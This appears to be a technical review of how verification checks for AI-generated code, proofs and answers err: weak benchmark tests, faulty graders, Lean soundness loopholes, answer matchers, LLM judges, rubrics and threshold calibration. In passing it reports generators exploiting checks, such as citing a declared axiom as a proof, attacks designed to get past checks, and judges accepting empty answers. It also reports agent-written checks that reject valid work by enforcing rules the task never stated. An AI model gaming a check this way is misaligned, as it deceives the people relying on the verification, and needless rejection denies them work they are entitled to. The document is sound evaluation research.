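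Developers wrote these tests to confirm one fix, so the tests may not separate other correct fixes from incorrect ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but doesn't check the behaviour that matters. In one example from Django, a web framework, the patched code sends a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the reference solution first converts the password to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

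The grader also skips every test file that the original pull request left unchanged. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. They found that 68 patches broke something, an outgoing defect rate of 7.8%. One patch encoded session data in a form that Django's existing decoder couldn't read, and the test that showed this was in a file the grader skipped. A team can close this gap by running the whole suite.

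Even when the tests are adequate, the program that reads their results can be faulty. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and dropped 45 for this and other defects. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the program counted skipped tests as passes. Three SWE-bench tasks had parsing errors and gave full credit for an empty test report, so a patch that did nothing could pass. Running the check on the unchanged code is an easy way to catch this kind of fault, because the check should reject that code.

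Adding tests helps, but catching rare bugs takes many of them. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, consider a bug that affects a fraction ε of inputs. A program with this bug passes k random tests with probability (1 − ε)^k. If the bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests miss it about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. Developers can improve on random tests by choosing inputs that target particular failures, but only failures they think of. An overflow bug in Java's binary search went undetected for nearly a decade because the test inputs were never large enough to trigger it.

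### What share of passing patches is wrong

Researchers usually start with patches that passed and look for faults in them, so most published figures for code are outgoing defect rates. In an early example from 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, about 80-fold. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, roughly a third of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the larger suite.

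Wang and colleagues also looked for patches that behave differently from the reference solution. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows both patches to a language model and asks for a test that only one of them passes. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%). The researchers reviewed 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. They estimated an outgoing defect rate of 11% by scaling the 22 wrong patches up to all 260 and adding the wrong patches that only the full test suites had caught. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. Treating them all as wrong would give about 31%.

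Yu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote new tests, including some for relevant lines of code that no test had run. It then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the reference solution, and more tests to reject the versions that still passed. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, which gives the original tests an outgoing defect rate of 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

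High line coverage is weak evidence that a test suite will catch wrong patches. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Tests for the lines not yet run raised this only to 198, while tests based on the wrong versions raised it to 251. When the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand, they classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that missed edge cases.

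The TestJack audit by Yao and colleagues found 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts defective, but only 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the studies on that benchmark. Its last column estimates the false-accept rate by assuming that every patch the original tests rejected was defective. For example, Yao and colleagues found 61 defective patches among those that passed, and the tests had rejected 195 others, so the estimate is 61 in 256, or 24%.

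| Method | Passing patches | Outgoing defect rate | Estimated false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, an earlier set of added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% | 3% |
| All project tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% | 10% |
| PatchDiff, hand review and all project tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 11% | 13% |
| TestJack audit of each attempt (Yao and colleagues) | 805 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-ABS strengthened tests (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% | 36% |

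The estimates would be somewhat higher if the original tests had also rejected some correct patches. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate a specific change.

Much of the spread comes from how hard each team looked for defects. UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same 11,041 patches, but SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many as UTBoost. A harder search can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Excluding those tasks instead would lower it to 15.2%.

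Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to three other benchmarks, where it rejected 8.5% of passing attempts. Their own audit rejected only half of those attempts, and the SWE-ABS tests rejected only a tenth of all the attempts that the audit rejected. The two methods therefore differ in both how many outputs they reject and which ones.

PatchDiff's estimated false-accept rate is lower than TestJack's on SWE-bench Verified, but its outgoing defect rate is higher because the agents it tested failed more often. They passed the tests on 58% of their attempts, while GPT-5.6, the newer model in the TestJack study, passed on 80%.

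Failure rates also explain most of the variation among the five benchmarks in the TestJack study.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Defective before the gate | Outgoing defect rate | Estimated false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 26% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 47% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 64% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 74% | 43.5% | 27% |
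| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 84% | 53.6% | 23% |

By this estimate, the tests on all five benchmarks pass about a quarter of defective attempts. The outgoing defect rates differ because agents fail much more often on the harder benchmarks. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon therefore have the highest rates even though, as Yao and colleagues point out, both use tests written specially to avoid weak checking. The estimates for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon are rough because they rest on few attempts, and SWE-Marathon contributed only two tasks. All five estimates also depend on the audit's rule for what counts as a defect, and Rajan's stricter review found far fewer defects on DeepSWE.

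METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether project maintainers would merge the patches. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI patches' merge rate by 0.68. With this adjustment, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with between half and two thirds without it.

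This is a share of accepted patches, like an outgoing defect rate, but it covers more than functional defects. Maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't solve the issue, broke other code or was poorly written. In its appendix, METR calls the merge rate a "false positive rate", although its denominator is the patches that passed.

The study's two main limitations are that the agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as human developers usually can, and that the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, for a team that wants to merge code without review, the maintainers' decision is a more relevant measure than the number of failed tests.

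### Checks that an agent writes

Many tasks come without tests, so a team may ask an agent to write the check. Yin and colleagues tested how well 19 models do this on 222 tasks that involve calling software tools, changing the state of an app or database, or patching code. For each task, the model saw the instructions and the working environment and wrote a program to accept or reject proposed solutions. The researchers ran these programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models hadn't seen. The valid solutions included alternatives to the reference solution, and some of the invalid ones were deliberate attacks on the check.

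Because the test set includes known invalid solutions, it can be used to measure a false-accept rate. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checks that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions. Their false-accept rate was therefore at most 5.4%, since crashes and time-outs also count as failures to reject. The same checks accepted only 67.4% of valid solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.1 on the benchmark's main metric, which is Youden's J multiplied by 100. However, the researchers constructed the invalid solutions, and a generator's real mistakes may be harder to catch.

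All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's checks rejected 95.4% of invalid solutions, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's, but accepted only 27.4% of valid ones. Someone who compared only false-accept rates would choose Doubao's checks over GPT-6 Astra's, even though Doubao's are much worse overall.

A check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero, and no attack can get past it, but its J is also zero. Yin and colleagues analysed detailed records for nine of the models and found that such checks caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checks rejected everything, depending on the settings.

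These useless checks also make the average false-accept rate look better. If 70 of 222 checks reject everything, an average of 5.4% across all of them means about 8% for the other 152. The 8% is the figure that matters to a user, because only those 152 checks would accept any output.

The faulty checks often enforced rules that the task didn't contain. In a banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query for a customer's past disputes. The check rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. In a shopping task, a check identified office items by keyword but missed headphones, so it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

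The agents had tried out their checks, but the trials didn't expose these mistakes. Yin and colleagues examined 16 such checks. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary rule. In the other eight, the agent submitted the check without ever seeing it accept a complete solution.

A team can guard against this by using a check only after it has accepted a known correct solution. The team should also try the check on correct solutions that differ from that one, because a check could accept the known solution and wrongly reject all others. Yin and colleagues recommend similar tests but didn't measure how much the tests help.

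Giving the agent more time to reason does not reliably reduce false accepts. In one setup, with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort raised, its checks for the tool-calling tasks accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones. They rejected only three of the invalid solutions accepted at the lower effort.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof gate can accept an invalid proof, which is a failure of soundness, or a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match what the user meant, which is a failure of fidelity. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, guards only against failures of soundness.

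*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes soundness failures in the software around Lean's kernel. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let a proof-search command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command, native_decide, relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. A problem file can also declare a statement as an axiom. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and a model can then cite the axiom as its answer.

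Teams can prevent most of these failures by using a current version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof and banning risky commands. The Lean community's comparator tool enforces strict rules about axioms and commands. Even then, the gate has to confirm that the accepted file proves the required theorem. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a contribution to a proof project in which the kernel had checked 21 supporting theorems, but none of them filled the gap in the proof of the main result.

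Failures of fidelity are harder to prevent because the checker has no access to the user's intention. Some occur because Lean gives every function a value for every input. For example, 2 / 0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else for certain inputs. Other statements omit a condition or contain assumptions that contradict each other. One problem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but its definition of a period allowed zero, which is a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet that assumption, so a model could prove any conclusion from it.

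Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases Lean could confirm the fault, for example with a counterexample. These counts can't be turned into an error rate because many warnings are false alarms and the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark. More than half of the confirmed faults (208) came from one benchmark, ProverBench, mainly because it uses axioms.

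A faulty statement can make a gate too strict or too lenient. The researchers tested two models on 20 problems with confirmed faults that made them impossible to prove. The models solved none of the originals, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another benchmark, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the models' scores. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than he intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

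A proof gate therefore needs a separate check that the formal statement matches the original. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI model to compare each formal statement with the published paper and look for subtle errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this kind of review on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. That is good enough to choose which statements a person should read, but it would still miss about one error in eleven.

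### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can also show that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do. But many correct programs may never get a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 189 short Lean programs, of which 142 passed their tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct, followed by up to 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 undecided. A check that required a proof would have rejected four in five of the programs that passed their tests, and many of the rejected programs may have been correct. Stronger models should leave fewer programs undecided.

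In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error for Astrogator, a formal verifier. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. For each task, the researchers wrote a formal query in a simple language close to English. Astrogator works out what changes a program would make to a computer and accepts the program if these include everything in the query. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and tests on virtual machines served as the oracle for nearly all of them.

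| | Correct | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrogator accepts | 277 | 70 | 347 |
| Astrogator rejects | 57 | 856 | 913 |
| Total | 334 | 926 | 1,260 |

The check accepted 70 of 926 defective programs, a false-accept rate of 7.6%, and rejected 57 of 334 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 17.1%. But because nearly three quarters of the programs were defective, the outgoing defect rate (the share of accepted programs that are defective) was 20.2%.

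Almost all of the false accepts came from gaps in the specification. In 61 of the 70 cases, the program would have met the query if the test machines had satisfied some extra assumption, such as having a certain user account. Another seven did something the user hadn't asked for. For example, one task was to restart a computer if necessary, and some programs restarted it every time. The other two came from details of Ansible that Astrogator handled wrongly.

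One task accounts for 49 of the 70 false accepts. The task was to copy a file from one place to another on a remote machine, but the programs copied it from the machine running Ansible. Without that task, the false-accept rate would be 2.4% and the outgoing defect rate 7%. With only 21 tasks, one gap in a specification can determine most of the result.

Astrogator can list the extra assumptions and actions in each program it accepts, but Councilman and colleagues accepted every such program without reviewing the list. A gate could instead send programs with extra assumptions or actions to a person. That would catch many of the false accepts, but it would also delay correct programs that make harmless assumptions, and the researchers didn't measure how many of those there are.

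## Choosing a check that compares or judges: answer matchers, reward models and LLM judges

Many outputs can't be checked by running them. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, but a medical explanation or an essay usually needs a model to judge it. Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Reward models and LLM judges can err badly in either direction, depending on the model, the prompt and the task.

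### Answer matchers

An answer matcher first extracts the final answer from the response, often by looking for a box in which the generator was instructed to put it. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, formatting commands and sometimes units. Finally, it compares the result with the reference, first as text and, in some matchers, also as numbers or with computer algebra.

Any of these steps can fail on a correct answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a matcher that rejects 45° when the reference is π/4. They tested three widely used matchers on one model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa was 0.93). About 99% or more of the answers the matchers accepted were correct. Averaged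 over the datasets, the matchers accepted 86%, 92% and 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

The 99% is a precision, so it doesn't directly give a false-accept rate. On the hardest of the four datasets, the best matcher had a precision of 98.8% and accepted 87.7% of correct answers. If 60% of the generator's answers are correct, these figures imply a false-accept rate of 1.6%. If 90% are correct, they imply 9.6%, because the false accepts come from a much smaller group of wrong answers.

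A matcher's settings can matter more than the choice of software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and ran four matchers on the rewrites. This test requires no labelling, because every rejection is an error. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of the four were the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With its default settings, the library accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its wrong rejections.

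These percentages show that a team can remove many false rejects with simple text cleaning, but they are not error rates for real outputs, since generators don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. The test also counts crashes separately from rejections. One matcher returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others, so its users need to fix its parsing, not its comparison rules.

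That same matcher accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference. It rejects 501 when the reference is 500, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, it accepted all of those with a reference of 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. Its false-accept rate on these answers was 16% only because 16% of the references were that large. On counting problems with answers of that size, it would accept every off-by-one mistake. Comparing whole numbers exactly would solve the problem.

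A matcher also accepts a wrong answer if the reference contains the same mistake, and no change to the matcher can fix this. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang, who found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query.

### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

A matcher reads only the final answer, so it accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind answers a matcher had accepted. In one solution, the model calculated a number as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but the problem needed only the whole part, which is 3 either way. In another, the model assumed three values of a function without justifying them and still arrived at the right maximum. The reviewers also counted solutions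 that skipped essential steps.

The study found flawed solutions from every model and on every dataset it examined. The flawed share of accepted answers was higher on harder problems, and higher for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower flawed share than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. The study didn't include models trained to reason at length, so the shares may differ for current models.

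Whether a matching answer with faulty reasoning counts as a false accept depends on what the gate is for. Suppose a matcher checks 1,000 answers and accepts exactly the 600 that match the reference, but 60 of those rest on faulty reasoning. For a user who needs only the number, the false-accept rate is zero. For a teacher who wants sound worked solutions, 460 outputs are defective (the 400 that don't match plus those 60), so the false-accept rate is 60/460, or 13%. The teacher's outgoing defect rate, which is the share of accepted answers that are defective, is 60/600, or 10%. The study's "false positive rate" is also a share of the accepted answers.

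Having a language model read the reasoning as well may not solve this problem. In the same study, GPT-4o and two large open models all did poorly at finding the flawed solutions among 453 that people had already checked.

### How reward models and LLM judges reach a verdict

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Developers train it on answers labelled correct or incorrect, or on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, so that better answers get higher scores. Some reward models score the whole response, and others score each step.

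An LLM judge receives instructions, the task and the response, and returns a verdict as text. Many judges write out their reasoning first. Some also receive a reference answer, which makes judging much easier because they can compare the response with it instead of solving the problem.

Huang and colleagues gave judges reference answers and tested them on answers that a matcher had rejected. The results of random guessing suggest that only about one in six of these rejected answers was correct. The best judge, a small model trained for this task, accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures imply a false-accept rate of roughly 2%.

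Judges that check their own work do far worse. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that language models checking their own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, a false-accept rate of about 90%. They rejected few correct answers. The same paper found that public tests for coding tasks caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs.

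Such judges probably lean towards accepting because they have to find a mistake before rejecting an answer, and a judge that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to detect it. Gupta and Joshi report that when several judges disagree about an answer, the answer is usually wrong, which also suggests that judges accept too often. Some judges accept empty answers, which becomes a serious problem when a generator is trained against them.

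### A judge and a reward model with opposite errors

Not all checks lean towards accepting. The table compares five checks. Gupta and Joshi take the figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from Cai, Wang and colleagues. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues measured the three reward models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The last column assumes 30% of the generator's outputs are defective.

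| Check | Test data | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | J | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0% |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 15% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 1.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 12% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 23% |

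The LLM verifier and AceMath-7B-RM have similar values of J, but a user would receive about ten times as many defects from the LLM verifier. AceMath-7B-RM lets fewer defects through because it is strict enough to reject two in five correct answers. That may be acceptable if the generator can produce another answer quickly, but may not be if each answer takes hours of computing.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi quote the MATH-500 figures without denominators, so the table treats them as shares of the wrong and of the correct answers, as the survey defines its error rates elsewhere. GSM8K's school word problems are easier than the problems in MATH-500. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A generator's real mistakes may be harder to catch, as they were for invented citations in *HALLMARK*. The false-accept rate in real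 use is therefore probably higher than 2.0%.

El Mansouri and colleagues also used a single threshold to convert each model's scores into verdicts, and a different threshold would reduce either false accepts or false rejects while increasing the other. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B accepted more than half of the programs with planted bugs, so the results don't show that reward models in general accept fewer defects than LLM judges.

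### How the prompt changes the errors

A judge's error rates can vary widely with its instructions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge, without running any code, whether Python functions met a written requirement. Each task had one correct function and one buggy one. The short prompt asked only for yes or no, while the long prompt also asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

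| Judge | False accepts, short prompt | False accepts, long prompt | False rejects, short prompt | False rejects, long prompt | J, short prompt | J, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 73.2% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 48.8% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
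| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The long prompt reduced false accepts for every model but increased false rejects by more, so J fell in all five cases. With the long prompt, the number of buggy functions GPT-4o accepted fell from 4 of 164 to none, but the number of correct functions it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

A team that cares mostly about defects reaching users might still prefer the long prompt. If 30% of the functions are buggy, the long prompt cuts the outgoing defect rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1.4% to 0.4%. But the effect of a prompt is hard to predict. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral Small for an explanation but not a fix, its false-accept rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

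Across the study's three benchmarks, false-accept rates ranged from 0% to 40% and false-reject rates from 22.5% to 92%. Unlike the mathematics judges, these judges mostly erred by rejecting correct code. In 48% of the 4,190 wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the stated reason was a faulty algorithm, often without an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the judge applied a requirement that the task didn't contain. Jin and Chen suggest running tests on both the original code and the judge's proposed fix before trusting a rejection.

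False-accept rates may be higher in real code review, because the study's functions were short and many of the bugs were planted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better on the same tasks.

### Harder tasks and judges from the same family

Judges make more errors on harder tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose LLMs lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. They also cite *Variation in Verification*, in which judges without a reference wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter.

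The choice of test cases can therefore make a judge look good or bad. When Huang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the answers from their hardest dataset, 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. When they ran it only on the answers that a matcher had rejected, 64% of those it accepted were correct. A team that plans to use a judge only for difficult cases should measure it on those cases.

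A judge's false-accept rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Making a judge larger didn't reliably help, because false-accept rates within a family often rose with size.

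Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, but the result is consistent with this explanation. In practice, it is better to choose a judge from a different family than the generator, although judges from different families can still share errors.

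Newer judges have these problems too. As earlier sections showed, Claude Sonnet 5 did little better on multiple-choice answers than a judge that accepts every answer, and most of GPT-5.2's warnings about formal mathematical statements were false alarms. We can't infer much from either result about how these models would judge an essay or a medical answer.

### Rubric judges

For open-ended work, a team can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to mark one by one, instead of asking it whether the answer is good. A medical rubric might ask whether the answer names the likely diagnosis and tells the patient when to seek urgent care. Gupta and Joshi cite two 2026 studies that measured how accurately judges apply such criteria.

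Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. The judge had 10.3% false accepts and 6.8% false rejects on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. The panel served as the oracle, so these figures exclude any mistakes the judge shared with it.

Small error rates on individual criteria can add up. Suppose a gate accepts an answer only if the judge passes it on all ten criteria, and the judge errs independently on each one at the medical rates. An answer that meets every criterion passes with probability 0.932¹⁰, or 49%, so the gate rejects about half of the good answers. An answer that fails one criterion passes with probability 0.103 × 0.932⁹, or about 5.5%. Requiring the judge to pass only nine of the ten would accept many more good answers, but also most answers that fail one criterion. If one criterion is critical to safety, the gate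 should require it separately.

Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges in *RubricEval*, a benchmark of individual rubric decisions. On the harder half of the disputed items, balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of defective items rejected, so it equals (1 + J) / 2. The worst judge therefore had a J of about 0.11, close to the 0 expected from guessing, and the best about 0.70. These items were deliberately difficult, so the same judges should do better on ordinary ones.

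### A wrong verdict and a wrong rubric

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still accept a bad answer if the rubric omits something important. For example, if a medical rubric has no criterion about allergies, an answer that recommends penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it can meet every criterion, and even a more accurate judge would accept it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models on rubric scores. With a strong judge doing the scoring, wrongly credited criteria did not become more common during training. But judges that compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric was rewarding something other than what those judges favored.

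How rubrics are written also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Gunjal and colleagues in which models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without reference answers.

To separate the two kinds of error, a team needs two sets of human labels. One group marks whether each answer meets each criterion, which measures how well the judge applies the rubric. Another group, without seeing the rubric, decides whether each answer is fit for use, which measures the false-accept rate of the whole gate. Suppose the second group finds 100 defective answers and the gate accepted 20 of them. If the first group agrees that 15 of the 20 met every criterion, those 15 errors come from the rubric. A perfect judge would then lower the false-accept rate only from 20% to 15%.

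## Setting the acceptance threshold on a scored check

Raising the threshold on a scored check lets fewer defective outputs through but rejects more correct ones. The judge in the first section scores patches from 0 to 10. Raising its threshold from 5 to 9 cuts the pass rate from 20% to 1% for defective patches and from 90% to 50% for correct ones.

Some developers use one threshold for every task. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) does this with a score between 0 and 1 that approximates the probability that a program is correct. According to the paper, tuning the threshold on labelled examples of the task at hand would be more accurate but take more work. With such labels, a team can choose the threshold by weighing the harm from false accepts against the harm from false rejects, or by setting a limit on the rate of one of them.

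### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Let p be the probability that an output with a given score is defective, L_a the loss from a false accept and L_r the loss from a false reject. Accepting the output has an expected loss of p × L_a, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_r. Accepting is cheaper when the first is smaller, which rearranges to

p < L_r / (L_a + L_r)

If merging a bad patch does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a patch should be accepted only if the probability that it is bad is below 1/21, or 4.8%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

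The limit applies to each output, not to the average of everything the gate accepts. The table sorts the harder batch from the first section by the judge's score. In that batch, 800 of the 1,000 patches are defective.

| Score | Correct | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 7 to below 9 | 60 | 56 | 48% |
| 5 to below 7 | 20 | 96 | 83% |
| Below 5 | 20 | 640 | 97% |

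If accepting a wrong patch is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, a group of patches is worth accepting only if fewer than 4.8% of them are wrong. Even the top group exceeds that limit, so rejecting everything gives the smallest loss. Doing so rejects 200 correct patches, for a loss of 200, while a threshold of 9 accepts 8 wrong patches and rejects 100 correct ones, for a loss of 8 × 20 + 100 = 260. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the limit rises to 9.1% and a threshold of 9 becomes worthwhile. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold in the table is 7.

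A threshold of 7 also gives the highest Youden's J. Because this batch has four defective patches for every correct one, choosing the threshold by J means treating a false reject as four times as bad as a false accept, which few teams would want.

The best threshold also depends on the batch. In the easier batch, where 300 of every 1,000 patches are defective, the same judge would give a score of 9 or more to 350 correct patches and 3 defective ones. Under 1% of the patches in that group are defective, so with losses of 20 to 1 the gate should accept them.

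A judge's raw score is rarely equal to 1 − p, so a team has to estimate p from labels. It can count defects in each score range, as in the table, or fit a curve such as a logistic regression. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes a logistic fit and a method based on Bayes' rule. Sarmah, Li and colleagues, who wrote it, recommend first asking the people responsible for the system how much risk they will tolerate. In their example, they convert a tolerance of 5% hallucinations into a 95% confidence level, and one of their methods then picks the point on the ROC curve with a 5% false-positive rate. If "positive" means accepted, this limits the false-accept rate to 5%, but far more than 5% of the accepted answers could still be hallucinated.

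The cost rule is only as good as the estimates of the two losses. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that people often can't put meaningful numbers on these losses, for example when deciding how readily a self-driving car should hand control to its driver. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a limit on the error rate instead.

### Certifying a limit on the outgoing defect rate

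In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv define coverage as the share of inputs the model answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. For a gate, coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and selective risk is the outgoing defect rate.

The aim is to accept as many outputs as possible while keeping the outgoing defect rate below a target α. A labelled sample may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee allows a small probability δ that the procedure picks a threshold that misses the target. With α and δ both set to 5%, the calibration works as follows.

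1. Draw a random sample of the generator's outputs and score them.
2. List candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient, before looking at any labels.
3. At the strictest threshold, label the accepted outputs and count the defects.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the outgoing defect rate. With n accepted outputs and x defects, the exact bound is the rate b at which the probability of seeing x or fewer defects falls to δ.
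5. If the bound is at or below α, move to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Accepted | Defective | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% | Pass |
| 9.0 | 140 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | Pass |
| 8.5 | 210 | 4 | 1.9% | 4.3% | Pass |
| 8.0 | 290 | 11 | 3.8% | 6.2% | Fail, so stop |

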